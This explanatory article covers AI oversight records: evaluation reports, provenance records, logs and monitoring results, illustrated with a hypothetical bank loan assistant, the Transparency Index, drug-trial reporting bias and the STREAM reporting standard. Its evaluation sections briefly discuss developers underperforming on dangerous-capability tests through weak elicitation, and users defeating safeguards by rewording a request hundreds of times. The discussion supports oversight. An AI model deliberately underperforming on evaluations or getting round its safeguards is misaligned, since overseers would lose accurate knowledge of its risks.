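# Standard records for AI oversight: evaluation reports, data provenance, logs and monitoring results

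## The four kinds of record and the people who rely on them

Records for AI oversight are the documents and data that people use to judge an AI system they did not build. Regulators, judges and customers can seldom run the system under the conditions that matter, and nobody can rerun a past period of its use, so they rely on what other people or the software recorded at the time. Most of these records fall into four kinds: evaluation reports, provenance records, logs and monitoring results. Each kind helps answer different questions, so a good record of one kind cannot replace a missing record of another.

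### What each record shows

An evaluation report describes a test of an AI model or system, including what the testers tested, how they tested it, what result they got and what they concluded. Readers use it to learn what the system could do when tested. The shortest reports are a single line, such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", where MATH is a family of mathematics benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule). *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces that number to the accuracy on the advanced part of one benchmark, MATH-500, within a collection from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Someone who saw only the short line could easily mistake the number for a score on the whole family.

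It also matters who did the testing. A first-party report comes from the maker of the system tested, and a third-party report comes from someone independent of the maker. Readers can rarely compare the two, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs that Reuel and colleagues collected.

A provenance record describes where data came from, who changed it and how, and on what terms others may use it. It shows what went into a system. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), a guide to the provenance standard of the web-standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing". For example, a record might read, "Posts from June 2020 with the hashtags #rugby and #football. A university team collected them in July 2020 and removed the user names. Research use only."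 The dataset is an example from *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST; the other details are invented. Whoever collects or alters data is best placed to write this record, so one model can have provenance records written by different people.

A log is a time-stamped record of events that a system writes automatically while it runs. It shows what the system did on a given occasion, such as "09:14:02, program sends request to language model, version 7. 09:14:05, model returns answer." Somebody decides beforehand which events the software will capture, and that choice is easy to get wrong when part of the system belongs to another company. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers guiding questions for makers of hiring software, including whether the log captures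 each call to an outside component, the output that came back and the component's version. Without those entries, an investigator cannot reconstruct what the outside component contributed.

A monitoring result is a finding about a system's overall behaviour or effects after release, drawn from logs, samples, complaints or studies. An invented example for a shop's chatbot is "Since the March update, staff have had to take over 13% of customer chats, up from 8%." Providers and deployers produce such findings, as do outside researchers who can get the data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also from NIST, sorts monitoring by the question behind it: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, whether people can understand it and its quality is good, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it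 complies with the rules, and whether it promotes human flourishing. The last is much harder to measure.

Monitoring picks up things that a test before release cannot, because such tests mostly take place in controlled settings, as Rao and colleagues point out, and because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. A log entry concerns one event, while a monitoring result concerns a pattern across many. An incident report also concerns one event, but specifically one in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it.

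### A refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a bank bases its loan decisions on assessments from an AI assistant, version 2.3, which reads each application and its attachments. A software company sells the assistant to banks under its own name. That company did not train the language model inside the assistant, but pays another company for access to it. The bank refuses an applicant, who wants to know why.

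Three companies have a role in that refusal. The developer trains the model. The provider, here the software company, puts a system on the market under its own name. The deployer, here the bank, uses the system in its own work.

The EU's AI Act defines these roles slightly differently. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions as of May 2026, applies "provider" to anyone who develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A company that trains a model and sells access to it is therefore also the provider of that model, and the software company is a "downstream provider". Keeping "developer" for the company that trains the model avoids this overlap. One firm can also hold two roles. If the bank had ordered a custom assistant and put it into service under its own name, it might have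 counted as both provider and deployer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the words "have an AI system developed" don't settle how much control over outsourced work makes the client a provider.

The roles depend on the distinction between a model and a system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed the definitions in research papers and in more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that many of them did not separate the two clearly. They propose defining a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the structure that arranges them), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface through which inputs arrive and outputs leave. Under *Recital 97*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, a model similarly needs further components, such as a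 user interface, to become a system. The European Commission applies this distinction to AI agents, which will typically count as systems because they usually have some form of interface.

In the loan case, the model takes in text and produces text. The assistant adds the instructions sent to the model with each application, the software that extracts figures from payslips, and the screen on which bank staff see the result. Any of these could have caused the refusal even if the model worked as designed. A Chinese court has already had to decide a similar question, in a case that Sun and colleagues describe. It convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because the application's components had prompted the model to produce the material.

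A test of the model is not a test of the assistant built on it, although it is often the only test available. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products. Nearly all run on one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini, and only four come with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

The boundary of a system is also unclear. Sun and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring program. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many laws have borrowed, described an AI system as having a part that acts on the world. On a strict reading, a program that produces a credit score has no such part, because the bank's staff approve or deny the loan. But the OECD's diagram allows that part to be human, which would make the staff part of the system. On either reading, a record that covers only the software leaves out the people who made the decision.

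### Fields, schemas, formats and standards

A record consists of fields, each an entry for one defined aspect of the thing described, such as "model version" or "date of test". Metadata is data about other data. In an evaluation report, the score is the result, and the date, model version and tester's name are metadata. The score is close to useless without them. Reuel and colleagues work with records that have a field for the tester's relationship to the model, with the values first-party, third-party and collaborative.

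A schema specifies, in machine-readable form, which fields a record has, their types (text, number, date) and which are required. Software can compare a record with its schema and reject it if a required field is missing. This check is useful but quite shallow. Brandes (2026) tested it in *Record Sufficiency* on 164 deliberately damaged versions of three made-up decision records. It caught every version that lacked a required field and none of the others. It also accepted a record in which the fields for the claim, the rule and the way to challenge the decision were present but empty.

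A format is the way a record is stored in a file, such as JSON or XML for software to process, or perhaps a PDF for people to read. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend publishing one version for software and one for people. A standard is a published specification that many organisations agree to follow. It may fix the fields, the schema, the format or all of these, so that records from different makers are comparable. The W3C's provenance standard, for example, has one common vocabulary, several file formats for expressing it, and a set of constraints that programmers can use to build software that checks records.

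The NIST draft is at an earlier stage of the same process. After revision, it goes to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in international AI standards work. If the international subcommittee accepts it, members begin their usual negotiation. Use of the resulting standard would be voluntary, and the word "shall" in such a text marks only what a record must contain before its author can claim conformity. The draft's basic templates require only one field, with enough information to identify the dataset or model the record describes. That is a sensible place to start, since an excellent report on version 2.2 of the loan assistant may not help someone assessed by version 2.3.

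### Who reads the records

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets out which records an organisation should keep when it automates decisions. It uses the scholar Mark Bovens's idea that an account is always given by an actor to a forum, a person or body that can question the actor. Bovens's forums are elected representatives, courts, auditors and regulators, professional peers, and civil society together with individual people. The same record rarely suits all of them. If a bank automates its decisions on applications, a financial regulator wants to know whether the bank complied with the rules, a court may need to decide who is liable, and an applicant cares about the decision on their own application.

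A customer, such as a bank choosing an assistant, reads an evaluation report to find out whether the product meets its needs. A researcher needs enough detail to repeat the test. Journalists usually have none of these records, so they rely on what companies publish, what sources give them and what they can learn by testing a system from outside.

Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information, or information in the wrong form, can hide a process as effectively as secrecy does. One alternative to giving everyone everything is to present the same record in different ways. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Nearly all the technical evaluators asked whether they could rerun a test, and every policy participant asked who had reported the result. The resulting tool has two views. If a report omits a test's settings, the research view lists the missing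 fields by name, and the summary view displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

When many readers can use a record in this way, it becomes what philosophers would call a shared epistemic resource, meaning evidence that many parties can draw and build on without having produced it. Edidin (2025), in *Beyond testimony*, maps the ways people get such resources from one another. Bare testimony is at one end, where the listener has only the speaker's word. A mathematical theorem with its proof is at the other, because the reader gets the same evidence the author had. A published research report lies in between. It contains enough that readers need not simply take the authors' word for the conclusion, but they still have to trust the authors to some degree. AI records mostly lie there too. Edidin also counts public libraries and archives as open-ended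 shared resources, from which people take what they need for purposes the donor never thought of.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a small archive of this kind, which collects publicly disclosed failures of AI agents and links to the evidence. A tester who was not involved in the failures can compare them with a planned set of tests and see which kinds of failure the tests miss. The registry cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because public disclosures do not include how often the agents ran without trouble. People who build on a record also need a way to correct it. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports name any outside evaluator, link to the assessment of the version tested, and include a procedure for challenging their claims.

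### Who holds what in the loan case

The bank's log is evidence, but it is not shared while it stays on the bank's server. The applicant has a copy of the application and a refusal letter. The other records are split among the three companies and an outside tester the provider hired.

| | Developer of the model | Provider of the assistant | Bank (deployer) | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
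| Evaluation reports | Tests of the model | Tests of the assistant | Its own trial before adopting the assistant | Report on the assistant, with the raw results |
| Provenance records | Sources of the model's training data | Sources of the data for adapting and testing the assistant | Sources of the data about the applicant | Sources of its test cases |
| Logs | Requests that reached the model, and its answers | The assistant's internal steps | The application, the assistant's output, and what staff did next | Logs of its own test runs only |
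| Monitoring results | The model's behaviour across all customers | The assistant's performance across all banks | Refusals, complaints and corrections at this bank | None |

The bank is the only one of the four that the applicant has dealt with, and it may be unable to produce what the others hold. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected intellectual property. They recommend that buyers of such systems make sure in advance that they can audit suppliers or compel them to provide information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also points out that many developers and deployers do not keep interaction logs for long, because of storage costs or privacy policies. If an applicant complains after six months, the developer's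 part of the log may no longer exist.

Even a complete set of records might not tell the applicant why the decision was made. Article 86 of the AI Act lets an affected person ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues that a provider can log enough to oversee the system as a whole and still be unable to identify which step determined a contested decision. *EIO-Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a trace (a step-by-step log) records what happened and provenance shows where something came from, but neither settles what the evidence means for a claim about the system.

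Brandes thinks organisations tend to keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but lose the step between them. Brandes proposes a separate decision record, which the deciding authority makes when it decides. In the loan case, the bank would write a note on the day of the refusal stating which lending rule it applied, who applied it, to which documents, and how the applicant can contest the result. Neither the developer nor the provider could write that note for the bank.

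## Why oversight needs records in a common form

The argument for keeping AI oversight records in a common form has four steps:

1. Outsiders must decide on evidence that insiders produce.
2. They can seldom repeat the tests.
3. So their decisions can be no better than the record.
4. They can combine evidence from many sources only if those sources record it alike.

The claims about insiders and repetition hold up well. The other two are too strong as they stand.

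### Testing the argument

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their main model. Twelve published their own tests of what the model can do, but only five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate its risks. Outside testers reduce dependence on insiders, but a judge or a bank still receives their work as a document someone else wrote.

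Only two of the 13 companies, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for risk tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, that even a very detailed report may not let an outsider repeat a test, because the tester may have used a private version of the model or private questions. Their example is OpenAI's report on its o3 model, which includes a published benchmark that the company had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. Someone who downloaded the public version would be running a different test. The main exception is a model whose weights (its trained parameters) are public, as they were for five of the 13 companies. Anyone with the hardware can test such a model, though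 not the products that other companies build on it.

A regulator can run its own tests, listen to a whistleblower, or treat a gap in the record as a warning, so its decision can be better than the record. But the decision depends on the record for facts that have no other source, such as what the assistant did on the day of the refusal, or how many tests the provider ran before it reported one.

Records in a common form need to share a minimum set of facts, but the tests they describe and their page layouts can differ. For example, medical researchers often pool trials that measured patients on different scales. They divide the difference between the treated and untreated groups by the spread of the scores, which gives a standardised effect size. They can do this only if each trial's report contains the figures needed for the calculation.

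Software makes the layout even less important. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for six companies' disclosures alongside the human team. For the average company, the agent found more than the humans on 13 of the 100 indicators and missed something they had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material that experts had to remove. A current language model could probably combine forty differently arranged test reports into one table, but it could not supply information that nobody recorded.

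### Why companies supply too little

Wan and colleagues call transparency about AI companies "an essential public good". Economists use the term for something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that is hard to withhold from those who did not pay. A published test report fits this description. The company pays to write it and takes the legal risk, while much of the benefit goes to researchers, rivals and people like the loan applicant. A common format has the further problem of being worth little until other companies use it too.

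This account fits what companies choose to publish. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help sell a model, whereas risk results could lead to lawsuits. They also think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data.

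Some companies disclose a great deal. IBM scored 95 out of 100, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The top three sell mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask for assurances because they take on some of the model's risks. The market can therefore produce good records for buyers with bargaining power. The bank may be able to get the records it needs through its contract with the provider, but the applicant has no such contract.

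### Did transparency really fall in 2025?

The Index's average scores for 2024 (58) and 2025 (40.69) are not directly comparable, though people often cite the drop as a sharp decline in openness. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new in 2025, 36 were adapted from old ones and 9 stayed the same. Several became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but it now has to list those it specifically trained for.

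The set of companies also changed, which probably explains more of the fall. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the Index and averaged about 22 points. Nine companies received scores in both years, and seven of them did worse. For the eight whose change the paper reports, the average loss was about 6 points, compared with 17 for the Index as a whole. Even that smaller loss combines real changes in disclosure with the effects of stricter indicators and a change in who wrote some of the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024, and the Index team wrote them in 2025.

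Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs stated the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. The number of companies that prepared reports for the Index also fell, from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025. Wan and colleagues expected the AI Act's requirement for a public summary of training data to raise scores in 2026. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December of that year.

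### What happened in medicine

The best evidence of what can go wrong when outsiders see only published results comes from medicine. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it begins, so researchers can compare the FDA's files with the journal articles.

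In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's judgments of 74 trials with what journals published about them. The trials covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals left 22 of those unpublished, published 11 in a way that the researchers thought conveyed a positive result, and published only 3 as negative or questionable. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% positive. The drugs' apparent effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. The researchers could not tell whether the companies had held back the bad results or the journals had rejected them.

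*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, a later study of those trials and 31 newer ones, explains how ten negative trials came to be published as positive. The published articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Readers could not have discovered this without the FDA's files. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review, lists examples from 40 medical conditions, so the problem is not limited to antidepressants.

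One remedy is for researchers to enter a trial in a public registry and declare beforehand which outcome will count as the main result. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards were registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) showed such a benefit.

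The study's most persuasive evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials might have counted as successes, much like the earlier trials. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether the later trials faced tougher comparisons, but about the same share used a placebo in both periods. They could not rule out that better ordinary care had made new treatments look less useful, and they say their design cannot show cause. Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials had begun before the registry opened in 2000, so registration could commit researchers to an outcome before publication, but not always before the trial started.

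Reporting has since improved, but only partly. In a follow-up to the 2008 study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials that journals reported faithfully had risen from 11% to 47%. In one of the remaining cases, an article pooled two negative trials, used a method other than the main one to account for patients who had dropped out, and announced a positive result. The separate negative results began on the fifth page of the results section. Turner and colleagues think the new registration rules probably played a major role in the improvement, but they also mention lawsuits and bad publicity. They note that the authorities had left more than $5 billion in fines for late or missing results uncollected.

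### Where the comparison with AI fails

The FDA's files are useful because they are nearly complete. AI developers generally do not have to send a regulator the plan for each test before they run it, so outsiders cannot count the tests that went unreported. A complete register would also be harder to keep for AI than for drugs. A large drug trial takes years, but a developer can run a benchmark many times in a day with slightly different settings, often as part of ordinary engineering. A more realistic register would include only the tests that a company intends to rely on when deciding whether to release a model.

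A company running a drug trial wants to find an effect, but a company testing its AI model for dangerous capabilities may prefer to find nothing, and it can get that result by not trying very hard. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of a model report often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or poor elicitation, which is the work of bringing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools and other methods. Declaring the main outcome in advance would not solve this problem, so the report also has to describe the elicitation effort.

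An AI assistant is also less stable than a drug, since its provider may update it every few weeks while a drug's chemical formula stays the same. A benchmark can also lose its value if its questions end up in a model's training data, and none of the 13 companies in the Index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. However, repeating a benchmark is far cheaper than repeating a drug trial, provided the tester has access to the right model and a full description of the method.

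### Five questions for any record

These failures suggest five questions that a reader should be able to answer from any shared record.

1. **Who made it?** Companies publish flattering results more readily than worrying ones, so readers need to know the author's name, employer and source of payment.
2. **What exactly does it describe?** Readers need the exact version of the model or system. Six of the 13 companies in the Index do not disclose how they number and retire versions of their models.
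3. **How did the author produce it?** The o3 report shows why the name of a benchmark is not enough. Readers also need the changes to the questions, the model's settings and the method of scoring.
4. **What did the author leave out?** The 22 missing antidepressant trials changed the whole picture. The author should state how many tests were run, which results are missing and why.
5. **Has anyone changed it since?** A corrected error and a convenient change of main outcome can look identical if only the latest version survives. Readers need the earlier version, along with the date and reason for the change.

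These questions also apply to records other than test reports. For a log, the fourth question would cover events the software was not set to capture, and the fifth would cover entries that someone later edited or deleted.

Good answers on a reporting form can describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. Dishonest authors can also give false answers. Volkswagen manipulated its diesel emissions tests, one of several corporate scandals that McCaslin and colleagues cite, and a better form would not have prevented that. Detailed answers do, however, give an investigator more specific statements to check.

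### Objections

Critics worry that early standards will freeze an immature science. McCaslin and colleagues reply by calling their standard "version 1" and promising to revise it as methods improve. The Transparency Index shows why revision is needed and how it makes results harder to compare. Its first list of indicators, from 2023, omitted synthetic training data and the protocols that AI agents use, and most of the list was rewritten within two years. As a result, nobody can say exactly how much disclosure changed between 2024 and 2025. A sensible compromise is to keep a small core stable, perhaps little more than the five questions, and let the technical details change.

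Another worry is that paperwork will take time away from safety work. One company declined to take part in the Index because its team was too busy to prepare a report. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a standard can save effort, because developers write these reports under commercial deadlines and lose time working out what to include. That is plausible, but they do not measure the savings. The objection applies more to long questionnaires than to notes on how a test was run, which the company's own engineers need to repeat the test.

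Small companies may struggle most with the cost. Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google or Amazon and scored well above both, so small developers can evidently produce detailed records. But these two small developers volunteered, and their business customers may have rewarded them for it, so their example is weak evidence that a small bank that merely uses an AI product could do the same. Scaling requirements to the company's size and the system's risk would help, as would letting a supplier give every customer the same record instead of filling in a different form for each.

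Industry groups accept standards in principle but resist some of the contents. Richards (2025) gave the view of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in a comment on NIST's draft templates for documenting datasets and models. The Chamber supports voluntary standards and praises the flexibility of the model template, but it wants less prescriptive wording and asks NIST to drop the fields for model size, algorithm types and training settings. It also warns that detailed descriptions of training data could breach licences and invite lawsuits. The legal worry is real, but developers could state in the public record that information is missing for legal reasons and give the details to a regulator.

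### Do people follow templates?

Companies may also fill in a template with words that fit the headings but give little information. In the 2025 Index, Anthropic gave the same statement about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators, which at least shows readers that it chose not to answer. IBM copied the format of the sample answers almost everywhere, but it included real information, such as an estimated cost of $10 million for its model.

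Voluntary templates fare worse on Hugging Face, the largest open collection of AI models, where developers can attach a "model card" describing each model. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, downloaded about 1.58 million cards and found that 753,881 models, about a third of the total, had none. They compared samples of the cards with an outline of NIST's templates from September 2025. A card passed if one of its headings overlapped by a quarter with a heading in the template. Even so, for the model template, only 35% of 92 cards from models with a wide range of download counts passed, compared with 54% of 39 cards from the most popular models.

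Most of the cards' authors had probably never seen NIST's outline, so these figures measure how closely the cards resemble it more than whether authors chose not to follow it. The study's word counts should also be treated with caution, because they imply that "number" and "available" appear in none of the 1.58 million cards, which can't be right. The two most common words were "information" and "needed". Hugging Face's template contains the placeholder "More Information Needed", which many authors seem to have left in place. TAIRC's *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like* describes an earlier analysis of 32,111 cards, in which the evaluation and limitations sections were among those least often completed.

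Bajcsy and Keyrouz also asked whether better-documented models were downloaded more. In the sample of 92, a model's rank by downloads correlated only weakly with its card's rank by similarity to the templates (0.33, where 1 is a perfect match). Among the most popular models, the two ranks were not correlated. Developers can't expect careful documentation to bring many more downloads, so under a voluntary template many cards will probably remain half-empty.

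## Writing an evaluation report

An evaluation report should give readers who did not see the test enough information to judge how far to trust its result. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for chemical and biological tests, is a good guide to what to include. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups, which roughly follow the order in which an author would write the report. Most of the criteria also suit tests on other subjects. The table applies them to the outside tester's report in the loan case, with invented entries.

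| STREAM group | What the author states | Entry for the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The danger or use in view, the results that would settle the matter, a sample question and answer | First assessment of personal loans, with bank staff making the decision; one sample application with the name changed |
| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, how reliably | 500 past applications from three banks; two underwriters judged each one separately and agreed on 460, and a third decided the other 40 |
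| Model elicitation (3) | Exact version, active safeguards, effort to get good answers | Assistant version 2.3, standard instructions, all safeguards on |
| Model performance (3) | Typical scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | 440 correct (88%), 95% interval 85% to 91%, one run |
| Baseline performance (5) | Human scores, or another comparison and the reason for it | Loan officers with the same files: 90%; approving everyone: 80% |
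| Results interpretation (5) | Conclusion, what would have overturned it, disagreements | Fit to assist staff, unfit to refuse applicants by itself |

Official guidance adds detail to parts of this list. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until the end of March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to tests scored by software. As of early December, NIST's list of updates showed no final version. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside testers more practical instructions. The network has ten members, including the EU, the UK and the US.

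Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) wrote a shorter guide for the same network, *What information should AI evaluators share?* It recommends that testers disclose conflicts of interest, which is not among STREAM's 28 criteria. In the loan case, the provider hired the tester, so the tester should state this on the report's first page. ISED also refers readers to a report template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (which NIST now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), but warns that rigid forms can encourage gaming.

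### Three company reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to assess OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the researchers separately judged whether the company had satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied each criterion, and wrote down their reasons. The three researchers then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and asked the companies' safety teams for comments. All three had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that their judgements were partly subjective.

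Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any report. (The count is 23 rather than 28, probably because some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking.) Among other things, no company printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or named a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusions.

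Documentation for individual tests scored lower than this combined score. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, and the best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. OpenAI's documentation varied within one report, meeting 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The companies could improve their reports by copying each other. For the same virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two companies gave only human scores.

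The researchers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the industry average was presumably lower. All three reports came out before STREAM, which was published in August 2025. The figures therefore describe practice in spring 2025 and can't show whether companies have followed the standard since.

### Purpose, questions and scoring

The author should begin with the reason for the test, because the same model may be safe enough for one use and too risky for another. ISED contrasts a user who asks a question once with someone who rewords it hundreds of times to get a forbidden answer. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing that answer, someone who tries 200 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of getting it at least once. The loan assistant reads each application only once, so a single attempt is the right measure for it.

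Under STREAM, an evaluation report also includes a sample question with an answer. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues could not tell from the report's description of the test whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan. One example, redacted if necessary, would have made this clear while keeping the other 32 questions private.

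The answer format can matter as much as the questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, asks models to solve problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer, and its new model o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, in which the model has to find all the correct answers, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

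Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling, so it could no longer separate the models. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, which may account for part of the change. The company named its format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so this was not concealment. Still, a sentence on how the format might affect the result would have helped. OpenAI wrote a clear explanation of this kind for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

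Readers also need to know who marked the answers. If people did, the author should describe them, their method and how often they agreed. If a language model did, the author should name it, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its marks with human ones. The underwriters in the loan test disagreed on 40 applications, so the answer key is uncertain. If the third underwriter decided all 40 wrongly, the assistant's true score on the test could be anywhere from 80% to 96%.

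### The system and the effort put into testing it

Besides the product's name and version number, the network wants testers to record which company hosted the model, because hosts can run the same model with different limits on input length or store its parameters less precisely to save memory. Testers should also record the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model works on a problem before answering. More effort usually improves the score and costs more.

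For the loan assistant, the tester also has to identify the model inside it, the instructions it receives and the software that reads the payslips. The NIST templates by Amironesei and Dunietz are little help here because they cover only models and datasets. NIST left templates for whole systems for later because it judged that the practice of documenting them was less mature.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, for example by making it refuse. A test with safeguards on shows what most users will get, while a test with them off shows what someone might get after bypassing them. If a company tests only with safeguards on, its report can make the model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful attack, even if every number is correct. The author therefore has to state which safeguards were on and, if the test concerns misuse, ideally give results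 both with and without them.

The description of elicitation should include the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, and the settings that the tester tried and dropped. Trying many settings on the test cases can inflate the result. If the provider had adjusted the assistant's instructions on the same 500 applications later used to test it, the 88% would partly reflect adjustments that work only for those applications.

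To prevent this, the network recommends dividing the questions into separate sets. The tester uses two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for adjusting the settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This is sound for a large collection of questions, but a benchmark of 100 would leave only 20 to 30 for the final score, too few for a precise result. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute numbers matter more.

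### The result and its uncertainty

The assistant decided 440 of 500 applications correctly, so its observed accuracy is p = 440/500 = 0.88. The standard error measures how far such a figure typically lies from the true one by chance:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.88 × 0.12/500) ≈ 0.0145

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

0.88 ± 1.96 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.88 ± 0.028

This gives an interval of about 85% to 91%. If the tester drew many samples of 500 applications from the same population and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the assistant's accuracy in that population. The tester would need four times as many applications to halve the interval's width.

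In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74% to 89%. The formula above gives 76% to 90%. ISED's figures match the Wilson method, which works better for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. For the loan test, both methods give the same interval to the nearest percentage point.

An accuracy figure can mean benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, or generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, makes this distinction. The bank needs generalized accuracy because it wants to know how the model will do on future applicants.

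The simple formula suits generalized accuracy but gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are fixed and only the model's answers vary from run to run. Results can therefore show a clear difference between two models on the benchmark itself but not on similar questions in general. Running each question several times makes both estimates more precise, but the choice of questions always leaves some uncertainty in generalized accuracy.

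NIST also applied a more elaborate method, generalized linear mixed models, to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. This method estimates how difficult each question is and how capable each language model is. It often gave narrower intervals, but it required more assumptions about the data. Evaluators can use either method but should state which one they used and which kind of accuracy the interval describes.

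Checking whether two systems' intervals overlap, as readers often do, can miss a real difference when both systems answered the same questions. Suppose version 2.2 of the assistant had decided 425 of the same 500 applications correctly, or 85%, with an interval from 82% to 88% that overlaps with version 2.3's. Suppose also that version 2.3 corrected 20 of the old errors and made 5 new ones. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4 times in 1,000. Readers can make this comparison only if the tester shares the result for each application, preferably in machine-readable form.

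A single run also cannot show whether the assistant would decide the same application the same way twice. Researchers argue in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that testers should always run each task several times. In a study of 14 models, they ran each task five times and found that reliability had improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails different tasks each time. If the assistant always misread handwritten payslips, for example, the bank could send those applications to staff.

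For example, in NIST's data, the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about logical validity. Those averages don't show that the models' answers were more consistent on repeated table problems than on repeated logic questions.

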